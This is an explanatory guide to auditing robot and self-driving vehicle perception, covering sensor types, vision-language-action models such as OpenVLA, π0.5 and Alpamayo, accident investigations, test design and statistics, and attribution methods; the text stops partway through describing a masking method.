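# Auditing What Robots and Self-Driving Vehicles Perceive Before They Act

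## How robots and automated vehicles turn sensor data into action

Robots and automated vehicles act on data from their sensors. In a perception audit, the auditor tries to establish what the machine has detected in a scene, which parts of the scene its movements depend on, and whether those are the right parts. In older designs, an auditor could do much of this by reading the output of one program before it went into the next. Many newer machines use a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movement, and such a network has no obvious intermediate output to read.

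One prominent type of system is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements or a driving path. Google DeepMind introduced the type in 2023 with a robot model called RT-2. A VLA is one kind of *policy*, a trained function that maps what a robot or vehicle observes to what it does. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Robots and automated vehicles all have a *perception layer*, which consists of the sensors and whatever parts of the system turn their signals into the information the machine acts on. Engineers can identify where this layer ends in some designs, but doing so is much harder in a VLA.

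### What the sensors measure

A camera records brightness and colour on a grid of pixels. It captures details the other sensors miss, such as the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign, but a single camera does not measure distance. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return, which produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser picture, but it measures how fast an object is approaching as well as its distance, and rain and fog affect it less. A satellite positioning receiver calculates the vehicle's location from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. It does not detect other road users, so it is mainly used to place the vehicle on a map.

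Machines vary widely in which of these sensors they carry. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have lidar, cameras, radar and microphones, according to a ServeTheHome (2026) report from a processor design conference. The Alpamayo driving models, published by the chip company NVIDIA, use camera video and a record of the car's own recent motion, without lidar or radar. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes household robots with four cameras (one facing forward, one backward and one on each wrist) and readings of the robot's own joint angles, gripper position, torso height and speed. A system with only cameras must infer distance from images, so an auditor should look for distance errors that lidar would have caught.

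### One frame through a modular driving system

Suppose a car's forward camera records a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. In a modular driving system, the frame passes through a series of programs, each with one job. A *detection* program, usually a neural network, draws a box around the pedestrian and attaches a label and a confidence score. If the car has lidar, the software matches laser points to the pixels inside the box to get the pedestrian's distance. A *tracking* program links the box to boxes from earlier frames to calculate the pedestrian's speed and heading. A *prediction* program estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, often giving several possibilities. A *planning* program picks a path and a speed that keep the car clear of the pedestrian, and a controller converts the plan into steering and braking.

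NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) characterises this family of designs by its hand-crafted intermediate representations, meaning that a programmer decided what passes from each stage to the next. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of an entry for a vehicle that records its type, its speed and whether its turn signal is on. An auditor of such a system can print the list for our frame and look for the pedestrian. If the planner receives only this list, a pedestrian missing from it cannot affect the path, however clearly the camera showed them.

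The list's weakness is that it leaves things out. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that driving involves "a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer". An entry that gives a pedestrian's position and speed won't show that they are holding a phone unless someone added a field for that. Engineers have therefore moved towards systems that learn in training what information to pass along, which makes that information harder for people to read.

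### One frame through a robot model

OpenVLA, an open robot model, is a simple example of the alternative. According to the paper *OpenVLA* (2024), the model consists of a visual encoder, a small network called a projector, and a language model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It receives one camera image and one instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot".

The model first converts the image into *tokens*, units of input that the network handles as one vector each, or one long list of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, while in an image it is usually a small square patch. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA's encoder represents the image as 256 patches, and the projector converts each patch's representation into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The image tokens and the instruction's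 tokens then form one sequence.

That sequence passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which recomputes every token's vector from the output of the layer before. The part of a layer that moves information between tokens is called *attention*. In simplified form, the layer computes from each token's vector a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and then adds to token $i$ the sum $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$, with weights

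$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight is large when token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key. Training sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, so nobody chooses by hand which patch informs which word. In OpenVLA a token can draw only on tokens earlier in the sequence. In π0.5, a newer robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, image patches and instruction words draw on each other in both directions, so the vector at a patch that shows a tin of soup can come to carry something of the word "soup". The numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input are its *activations*, and they are the raw material for much of an audit.

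OpenVLA's final output is a movement, encoded as seven numbers that describe a small change in the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The network outputs these numbers as tokens, the same way a language model outputs words. According to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), the designers divided each number's range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, then replaced the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins.

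π0.5 adds a separate part for this last step. Its predecessor, described in *π0* (2024), joined a vision-language model of three billion parameters to an *action expert* of 300 million, a distinct set of weights that produces the movements from what the vision-language part has computed. π0.5 keeps that arrangement and works in two stages. Given a command such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a short subtask ("pick up the plate"). The action expert then generates a run of movements by a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes a recorded movement $a$, mixes it with random noise $\omega$ to get $\tau a + (1-\tau)\omega$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and trains the expert to output the difference $\omega - a$. In operation the expert starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each of which removes some of what it estimates to be noise.

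No stage in this process requires a list of objects. Physical Intelligence included object boxes in part of π0.5's training, but in Black and colleagues' formulation of the model, the movement depends on the images, the robot's own state and the subtask text, not on boxes. Nothing later in the process checks the result, so if the network gets the position of a glass wrong, the hand goes to the wrong place. The robot's motors follow targets that arrive fifty times a second, "without any additional trajectory planning or collision detection".

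### What training leaves inside

OpenVLA and π0.5 both began as vision-language models trained on images and text from the web. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing network on new data for a new purpose. OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned their model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. π0.5's training data was broader. It included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in around 100 homes, but other robots and web data supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first phase. Both models learn movements by imitation, so a network scores well when its movement matches the one in the recording. If the basket stood in the same spot in every demonstration, a network that memorised the spot would score as well as one that locates the basket, and an auditor could not tell them apart by their scores.

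*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) examines individual neurons in π0, OpenVLA and the models they were fine-tuned from, to see which output tokens each neuron makes more likely. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons had become devoted to movement, and many of the rest still corresponded to recognisable concepts from the web training. Tokens that stand for movements were most common in the last layer, but they made up at least a few per cent in every layer. The check for recognisable patterns used a sample of ten vectors per layer, so the proportions are rough. Still, the results are evidence against a clean division between early layers for perception and later layers for control.

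### One frame through a driving model

Alpamayo applies the same plan to cars. In the version that *Alpamayo-R1* describes (NVIDIA now calls it Alpamayo 1), the encoder cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and then halves the resolution in each direction, so a frame of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The standard setup uses four frames from each of four cameras, covering 0.4 seconds, which would make 2,560 tokens at that image size. The frame with the pedestrian accounts for 160 of them, and perhaps half a dozen of those cover the pedestrian, if the pedestrian is still some way off.

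The tokens go into a vision-language model together with the car's recent motion and any text command. The model writes a sentence or two of reasoning, and an action expert then produces 64 pairs of numbers, each an acceleration and a curvature for one tenth of a second. Simple equations of motion turn these into a path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA chose this encoding partly because it yields paths a car can physically follow. The path will therefore look smooth and competent to an auditor whether or not the pedestrian influenced it. In road tests the whole computation took 99 milliseconds.

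With 160 tokens per image, each token starts out as a description of a known square of one image, which helps auditors trace what influenced the car's action. But six to ten cameras would produce thousands of tokens at every time step, which takes a lot of computation, so *Alpamayo-R1* also supports encoders that merge the camera images first. One represents all the images as patches on three fixed planes through the space around the car, which takes 288 tokens per time step regardless of the number of cameras. Another compresses images from several cameras and several moments together and needs up to 20 times fewer tokens than the standard encoder. According to the paper, driving quality holds up well with both. However, a token then no longer corresponds to one place in one image, so an auditor who wants to show that a particular region caused the car to brake must also trace the token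 back through the merging.

The latest member of the family, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. It can also draw boxes around objects in response to a question. NVIDIA presents this as a way for reviewers to see which object an answer refers to. However, the published example code produces the boxes and the path in separate runs. A correct box around the pedestrian therefore shows that the network can locate the pedestrian when asked, but not that the path took the pedestrian into account.

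### Who uses which design

The two designs are the ends of a range. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator with a detailed public account of its system, falls between them. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both objects and learned vectors. It also describes a vision-language model for rare and complicated scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a third network, the "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A separate onboard layer then checks the path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the company's head of machine-learning platforms, shows the same arrangement and reports more than 170 million miles driven without a human at the wheel by the end of 2025.

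According to an Understanding AI article, Tesla and the British company Wayve favour a single network for the whole task, though Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert" subsystem about which little is public. Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all describe their training as "end-to-end", a phrase that misleads people. It means that training adjusts every part of the network in response to errors in the final driving decision. Waymo's system is trained this way and still produces an object list. Because the term describes only how a system was trained, an auditor should still ask what the system outputs along the way.

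Alpamayo's position is less settled. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) reports that Bolt, Lucid, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Volvo Cars and Einride are building on NVIDIA's Hyperion computers and sensors, which carmakers can pair with Alpamayo or their own software. None of these projects yet runs as a full commercial service. Mercedes-Benz is among the companies adopting the software. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) describes an agreement of 16 October that combines Alpamayo with Halos, a separate NVIDIA safety system.

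The published Alpamayo models do not run in cars. NVIDIA's information page *LLM Info*, updated in August 2026, calls them "teacher" models, which developers use to train smaller "student" networks that imitate them and fit on the vehicle's computer. NVIDIA expected the first production cars using these students around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A student may match its teacher's paths without matching how the teacher arrived at them, so findings about the open model do not automatically carry over to the car. This complication also applies to Waymo.

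The VLA has become a standard research design for robot arms. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes recent policies as mainly a vision-language model with an action head (the output part, of which the action expert is one type). Most use a vision-language model of two to four billion parameters. Driving research is more varied. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 130 methods by what appears between observation and action. The methods use written text, boxes and maps of occupied space, internal vectors that no human can read directly, or material from outside the network, such as retrieved memories or the output of other software. Text is the most common. The section on stated reasons discusses how far a written explanation reflects what determined the path.

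### Four questions inside "what does it perceive?"

People ask what a machine perceives as if that were one question. For an audit it helps to separate four:

1. Does the signal match the world? This concerns the sensor, before any network is involved.
2. Is the fact encoded? That is, could someone recover it from the network's activations?
3. Does the action depend on the fact? If the fact were different, would the machine do something else?
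4. Does that dependence hold in new conditions, such as another room, another layout or another time of day?

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a fine-tuned robot policy that puts a tin of alphabet soup in a basket on command, just as in its training demonstrations. When the researchers move the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy puts the soup on the floor.

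The signal seems to have been fine, since the basket was in view and nobody had tampered with the camera. But if a knock had turned the camera slightly after calibration, the soup could also have ended up on the floor, and the fix would be a tighter bracket rather than retraining.

We can't tell from the spilled soup whether the network encoded the basket's new position. The position may have been present in the activations but not used. Grant and colleagues did test whether networks encode another fact, the instruction given to the robot. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. In the late layers of all five VLAs they tested, the probes identified the category of instruction with over 99% accuracy.

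π0.5 did not always use the information it encoded. When the researchers told it *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 attempts, compared with 86.7% under the ordinary instruction. The "not" apparently had no effect on its movements, although the instruction as a whole evidently matters. On a set of simulated tasks where the scene gives strong clues to the goal, a blank instruction cut its success from 91.0% to 31.6%. As for the basket, Grant and colleagues argue that the policy's movements are tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. They support this by transplanting activations from one attempt at a task into another, a method the section on internal signals explains.

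Ordinary testing most easily misses the fourth question. With the basket in its usual place, a policy that aims at the basket and one that aims at a remembered spot make the same movement, and both pass. Only the five-centimetre shift distinguishes them. How much a policy depends on its instruction also varies with conditions. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 96.0% of attempts on tasks with strong visual clues, but in only 12.0% on tasks where the same scene allowed several goals. From the first set alone, a tester would have concluded that the model barely needs its instruction, which is the opposite of what the second set suggests.

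The design of the system determines how much of this an auditor can settle by inspection. In a strictly modular car, an auditor can answer the second question by reading the object list. The list also narrows the third, because the planner relies on nothing else. The first and fourth remain open, because the detector is a trained network and can fail on a scene unlike its training data. Waymo's system also has a readable list, but its decoder receives learned vectors as well, so a correct list does not prove that the path followed from it. π0.5 and Alpamayo may produce no list, or produce one only on request, and the second, third and fourth questions each need an experiment.

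## Deciding what the audit must show

A testable claim specifies the object, the conditions, the response the machine must make, and the failure rate the auditor will tolerate. An auditor can't test "the car sees pedestrians properly", because the manufacturer could explain away any miss as a special case. For the robot with the soup, a testable claim would be that it puts the tin in the basket in at least 95% of attempts, in ordinary room lighting, with the basket anywhere within ten centimetres of its usual spot. A policy that aims at a remembered spot would quickly fail this test.

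A precise claim can still miss the fault that matters. Accident investigations help because an auditor can take a real failure and ask which claims the machine would have passed anyway.

### What went wrong in four investigations

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. After each switch it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not predict that she was crossing. When it finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds remained, and it then delayed braking for one second, as designed,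 to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The record also shows that the software's unstable classification was a perception fault, and that its prediction and braking rules made the consequences worse. The car would have passed an audit that checked only whether it detects a person five seconds ahead.

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus near children who were getting off. The car had initially stopped, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why cars moved off again. The software has features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated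 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions, and some cars that were yielding to a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. By Waymo's account, the fault was in prediction and planning, since the cars were already yielding to the bus. A test of whether they detected school buses, or even whether they stopped for them, could easily have missed it.

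Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus, apparently for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how the car stopped and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The immediate error was human, not an ordinary perception or planning fault. The account does not settle how the software itself had interpreted the signals, or whether a remote answer should be enough to send the car past them.

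In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix, but it hasn't yet established their causes, so the record doesn't support a conclusion about the later incidents as a group. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and lists 19 violations documented by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's schools.

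It doesn't support one for comma.ai either. The company sells devices that car owners install themselves, which run driver assistance software called openpilot. NHTSA opened an investigation in September 2026 after five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles, two of which killed three people in total. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, quotes the agency's view that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles. That wording covers both a perception fault, in which openpilot misses a vehicle, and a planning fault, in which it detects the vehicle but brakes too little. Both are plausible, since comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect performance and also says that openpilot limits how hard it brakes by design, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). At least one of the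 fatal crashes may have involved a modified version of the software, so it is also somewhat uncertain exactly which system is under investigation.

The clearest perception fault is in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not recognise that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Failing to detect a vehicle and failing to recognise impaired cameras are different faults, so they need separate claims. According to Tesla, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.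 On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its preliminary investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers more than three million vehicles according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. The analysis appears to be still open.

### From the cases to claims

The table turns each case into a claim that the machine involved might have failed. The failure rates are illustrations.

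| Object | Conditions | Required response | Tolerated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on foot, with or without a bicycle | Crossing at night, away from a crosswalk | The predicted path crosses the car's lane from four seconds before contact, under any classification, and the car brakes in time | 1 in 1,000 |
| School bus with red lights flashing or stop arm extended | Every direction of approach, including side streets, with other traffic passing the bus | The car stops and stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is in | 1 in 1,000 |
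| Stopped vehicle in the lane | Highway speed, with and without emergency lights | Braking starts early enough to stop within the system's own braking limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| Camera impaired by glare, fog or dust | Daytime, with a supervising driver | The driver gets a warning at least ten seconds before the system can no longer detect a vehicle ahead | 1 in 100 |

The most important words in the school bus claim are "stays stopped". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, uses an even broader definition, which includes passing a bus that is preparing to load passengers, such as one whose stop arm has just begun to move. An auditor who adopted that definition would have to film buses before their signals were fully out, when a detector is probably weakest.

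The tolerated failure rate should depend on how often the situation arises. If each of the 2,895 Waymo cars met one stopped school bus a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about three violations a day, which an auditor might reasonably decide is too many.

Some claims in the table are only about behaviour, while the first also specifies an internal prediction. Auditors need both kinds, because a behavioural failure does not identify its cause. Regulators often combine the two. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes a letter in which the agency's head objects to driverless cars' "inability to detect and appropriately respond to" emergency scenes. It is reasonable to demand that a company fix both problems, but an audit should test detection and response separately, because better detection would not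 help a car that detects the flares and drives through them.

### Labelling the scene before the test

Before running anything, the auditor should also write down which objects in the scene ought to affect the machine. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines three labels for this as part of a set of test questions about recorded city drives.

An object is *active* if removing it would have changed what the car is doing now. Let $S$ be the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading at time $t_0$. Let $G$ be the scene and $G^{-X}$ the same scene with object $X$ absent for the previous two seconds. Then

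$$X \text{ is active} \iff S(G) \neq S(G^{-X})$$

An inactive object is *dormant* if it could become active within half a second through one physically possible change of its own. A visible object that is neither active nor dormant is a *distractor*. Suppose a car is driving through a green light, with a pedestrian standing by the crosswalk and another car parked on the shoulder. The light is active, the pedestrian is dormant because they might step out, and the parked car is a distractor.

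Each label predicts a test result. If the auditor turns the green light red, the car should stop. If the pedestrian steps into the road, the car should respond, but changing the pedestrian's coat should make no difference. Removing the parked car should not change the path.

For an audit, $S$ has to describe what a competent driver would do, not what the machine under test does. Otherwise anything the machine reacts to, including a shadow, would count as active, and the test could never reveal when the machine reacts to the wrong thing.

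The definitions also need some adjustment for safety work. Flashing lights and an extended stop arm are each enough reason to stop for a school bus, so removing only one changes nothing, and neither counts as active under a literal reading of the formula. The auditor should remove the two together and then test each alone. A window longer than half a second would also be safer, because a car at 50 km/h covers only about seven metres in that time, well under its stopping distance.

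A more serious gap is that the labels apply only to visible objects. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old girl who, Claims Journal reports, ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in a school zone. There was nobody to label until she appeared, but a careful driver would have reacted to the possibility that the SUV was hiding a child. The auditor therefore needs an extra label for objects that block the view of places people might come from.

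Labelling is error-prone even without these complications. Chembu and colleagues had an AI model draft a diagram of causes for each scene and had people check every one. The reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 diagrams. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal status, most often from cause to distractor. An auditor should therefore expect some disagreement about labels and settle it before seeing how the machine behaves.

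### What each level of access allows

With *outputs only*, the auditor sees the scene and what the machine did, which is enough to test behavioural claims. The auditor can stage a school bus stop and count failures, then change one object and count again to see whether the action depends on that object. These tests don't show whether a car that drove past the bus failed to detect it or detected it and drove on anyway.

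People outside the company and the agency often have less than this, because they can't stage anything and must work from crash reports. Lambert searched NHTSA's public data for the five comma.ai reports and found four. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises a similar problem with redactions in the federal records.

*Logs* can often show whether a fault lay in perception or planning. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked for video of each incident, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for the software version and the time of any request for remote help. If this did not explain the car's behaviour, Waymo was to add views of anything else in perception or planning that influenced the decision. For the fault behind the 2025 recall, such a log should show a bus in the right place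 but a wrong prediction of what it would do. A system that goes straight from images to a path may have no object positions or predictions to log.

Logs also cover only the events the company finds. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. An auditor should also ask how the company searched for the events it reports.

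With *full access to the weights*, the auditor can rerun the network on a recorded scene with the stop arm edited out. They can also read its activations, or overwrite them and see whether the path changes. OpenVLA and the published Alpamayo models allow this. But a car's behaviour also depends on the software around the network. Waymo's features for avoiding obstruction had caused no such problem until the prediction method changed, so an auditor who examined only one of these components could have found nothing wrong. For a deployed vehicle, full access has to include the complete software release and the sensor recordings to run it on.

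### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a machine fails each attempt independently with probability $p$. The chance of no failures in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

After 50 *rollouts* (complete attempts at a task) without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this upper limit when there are no failures. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 rollouts without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. Allowing one failure raises these numbers to 473 and about 4,740. The auditor must choose that allowance in advance, because a tester who keeps adding attempts after each failure until the result looks acceptable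 no longer has 95% confidence.

Good machines can also fail these tests. A machine with a true failure rate of 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% target, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 attempts. A developer who expects to pass should plan for a larger test that allows some failures.

The arithmetic assumes independent attempts drawn from the conditions in the claim, and robot tests often violate this. Attempts in the same layout tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is $\rho$ and each layout has $m$ attempts, the effective sample size is roughly $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. If a tester runs 30 layouts ten times each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 5%. Adding a new layout is therefore usually more informative than repeating an old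 one.

On public roads, the number of attempts is often hard to determine. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, because 25 violations can't be converted to a rate without that figure. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation, as the first known event in Waymo's recall report shows.

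The count also applies to only one version of the software. A single release introduced the school bus fault, so clean results from the previous release would have been misleading. A company that updates its cars every few weeks is unlikely to test them against thousands of stopped school buses on a track between updates, so most of the evidence for a 0.1% claim must come from simulation or from replaying recorded encounters. The audit must then also show that a simulated bus affects the software as a real one would.

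At failure rates this low, label errors also matter. Chembu and colleagues checked 365 of their finished questions and found three wrong, or 0.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28% to 2.39%. At that rate, a test of 2,995 scenes would contain about 25 wrong labels, while the claim allows about three real failures. Reviewing every apparent failure by hand would remove the false alarms but miss scenes where a wrong label let a real failure pass, so the auditor should also review a random sample of the passes.

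## Finding which parts of the image the action depends on

After listing the objects that should affect the machine, an auditor needs to find out which ones do. Researchers usually start with *attribution*, which scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output. The scores form a heat map when laid over the camera image. An auditor can make one by reading the network's attention weights, computing gradients, or masking parts of the image and measuring how the action changes. The heat maps look alike, but only masking directly tests whether the action depends on a region. Attention and gradients take less computation and are best used to suggest where to test.

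### Early maps from driving networks

PilotNet was a small NVIDIA network that steered a car using one camera. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for finding what its steering depended on. The method averages the activations in each image-processing layer to make one map per layer. It then works back from the last of these layers to the image, multiplying each layer's map by an enlarged copy of the result from the layer above. The final map highlighted lane lines, the bases of parked cars and grass at the road's edge.

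This map uses only activations, so a region could be highlighted without affecting the steering. To test this, the researchers took 200 images and shifted only the highlighted pixels sideways, then only the remaining pixels. Shifting the highlighted pixels changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the others had a much smaller effect. They had first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, so the test supports the general location of the highlights more than their exact outlines. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later PilotNet that outputs a path instead of a steering angle, so repeating the test would mean comparing whole paths.

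Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, ran a similar check on attention. They grouped the high-attention areas of each image into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time, and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. Blacking out the blob had no real effect for 62% of blobs in driving data from comma.ai and 58% in data from a Hyundai research centre. They attribute this to attention having to cover every place where something relevant might be, such as a bush where road signs often stand, even if it turns out not to matter.

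### Attention maps

As the first section described, a layer in a VLA adds $\sum_j w_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$. An attention map shows the weights $w_{ij}$ from an action-producing token to the image patches, averaged over *heads* (parallel copies of attention within a layer) and arranged as a picture. *ATA* (2026) uses such maps to highlight parts of a robot's camera image, and computes them from the queries and keys alone. Making the map takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the weights anyway.

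An attention map leaves out the value vectors. Suppose a patch of wall has a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1, while a patch of cup has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2. The wall contributes a vector of length 0.03 and the cup one of length 0.10, yet the wall looks six times as bright on the map.

The map also misses information that reaches the action indirectly. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked OpenVLA's action tokens from drawing on any image token while the model produced its movements. Success on one set of simulated tasks fell from 75.5% to 44.0%. The robot could still succeed presumably because image information had already passed into the text prompt's tokens, a route that a map of attention from action to image would not show. When the researchers blocked access to those text tokens instead, the robot never succeeded.

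π0.5 provides a case where a map and a masking test disagree. The interactive page *What Does Pi0.5 See?* displays the action expert's attention while a robot puts a tin of soup in a basket. The arm dominates the frame but gets little attention, and the page concludes that the model "largely ignores" it, since the joint readings already give its position. When Shi and colleagues painted over the gripper with background, however, π0.5's success dropped substantially. Covering the arm but leaving the gripper visible did much less harm. Their own attention maps also overlapped more with the robot and objects together than with the objects alone, so the dark arm may partly reflect which map the page displays. With eight heads and ten denoising steps, each layer offers 80 maps per camera, and they can look quite different.

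Some recent papers draw conclusions that these maps can't support. *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that walls and countertops receive minimal attention, "demonstrating the model's strong immunity to visual distractor noise". To demonstrate immunity, someone would have to change the wall and see whether the robot moves differently. Developers can also train a model to produce maps that look right. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains a robot model's attention towards the places people look, and the maps become sharper. This may well help the robot, but a sharp map is then weak evidence of what the robot's actions depend on, because the model was trained to produce it. Attention patterns can still help predict failures, as the section on runtime monitoring discusses.

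### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. An action consists of several numbers, so the auditor first has to reduce it to one. *STAR* (2026) projects the action $u$ onto its own direction and holds that direction fixed:

$$s = u \cdot \bar{u}, \qquad \bar{u} = \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert} \ \text{(held constant)}, \qquad G(x) = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

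A pixel scores highly if changing it would make the robot do more or less of what it is already doing, but scores zero if the change would only push the hand sideways. An auditor worried about sideways errors would therefore need a separate gradient for each component of the action. In *STAR*'s tests, gradients from the unmodified policy were often weak on the object of the task or spread over the robot and background. That could be a fault in the policy or noise in the method, and an auditor can't tell which from the map alone.

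Gradients can miss strong dependence because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a car's braking is $\min(1, 2e)$, where $e$ is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. At $e = 0.9$ the car brakes fully and the gradient is zero, although removing the pedestrian would release the brakes entirely. *Integrated gradients*, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies by the difference between the two inputs, which here gives the correct total of 1. Gradient maps are also noisy. *SmoothGrad* reduces the noise by averaging the maps over slightly altered copies of the image. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 copies.

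Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change greatly as a result. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, barely changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

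A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, and some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the task and data, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version, so failing them does not conclusively rule out a method. The weight-randomisation test still takes little enough computation to run on any map in an audit. If an auditor randomises the weights of π0.5's action expert and the heat map still highlights the same cup, the map does not explain the action.

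### Masking: the Interventional Significance Score

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, built a masking method for VLAs called the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). For each frame it works as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original image and record the action $a^*$.
2. Lay a 7-by-7 grid over the image and decide at random, for each cell, whether to keep it. The chance of keeping a cell is $p$.
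3. Replace the other cells with a blurred copy of the image.
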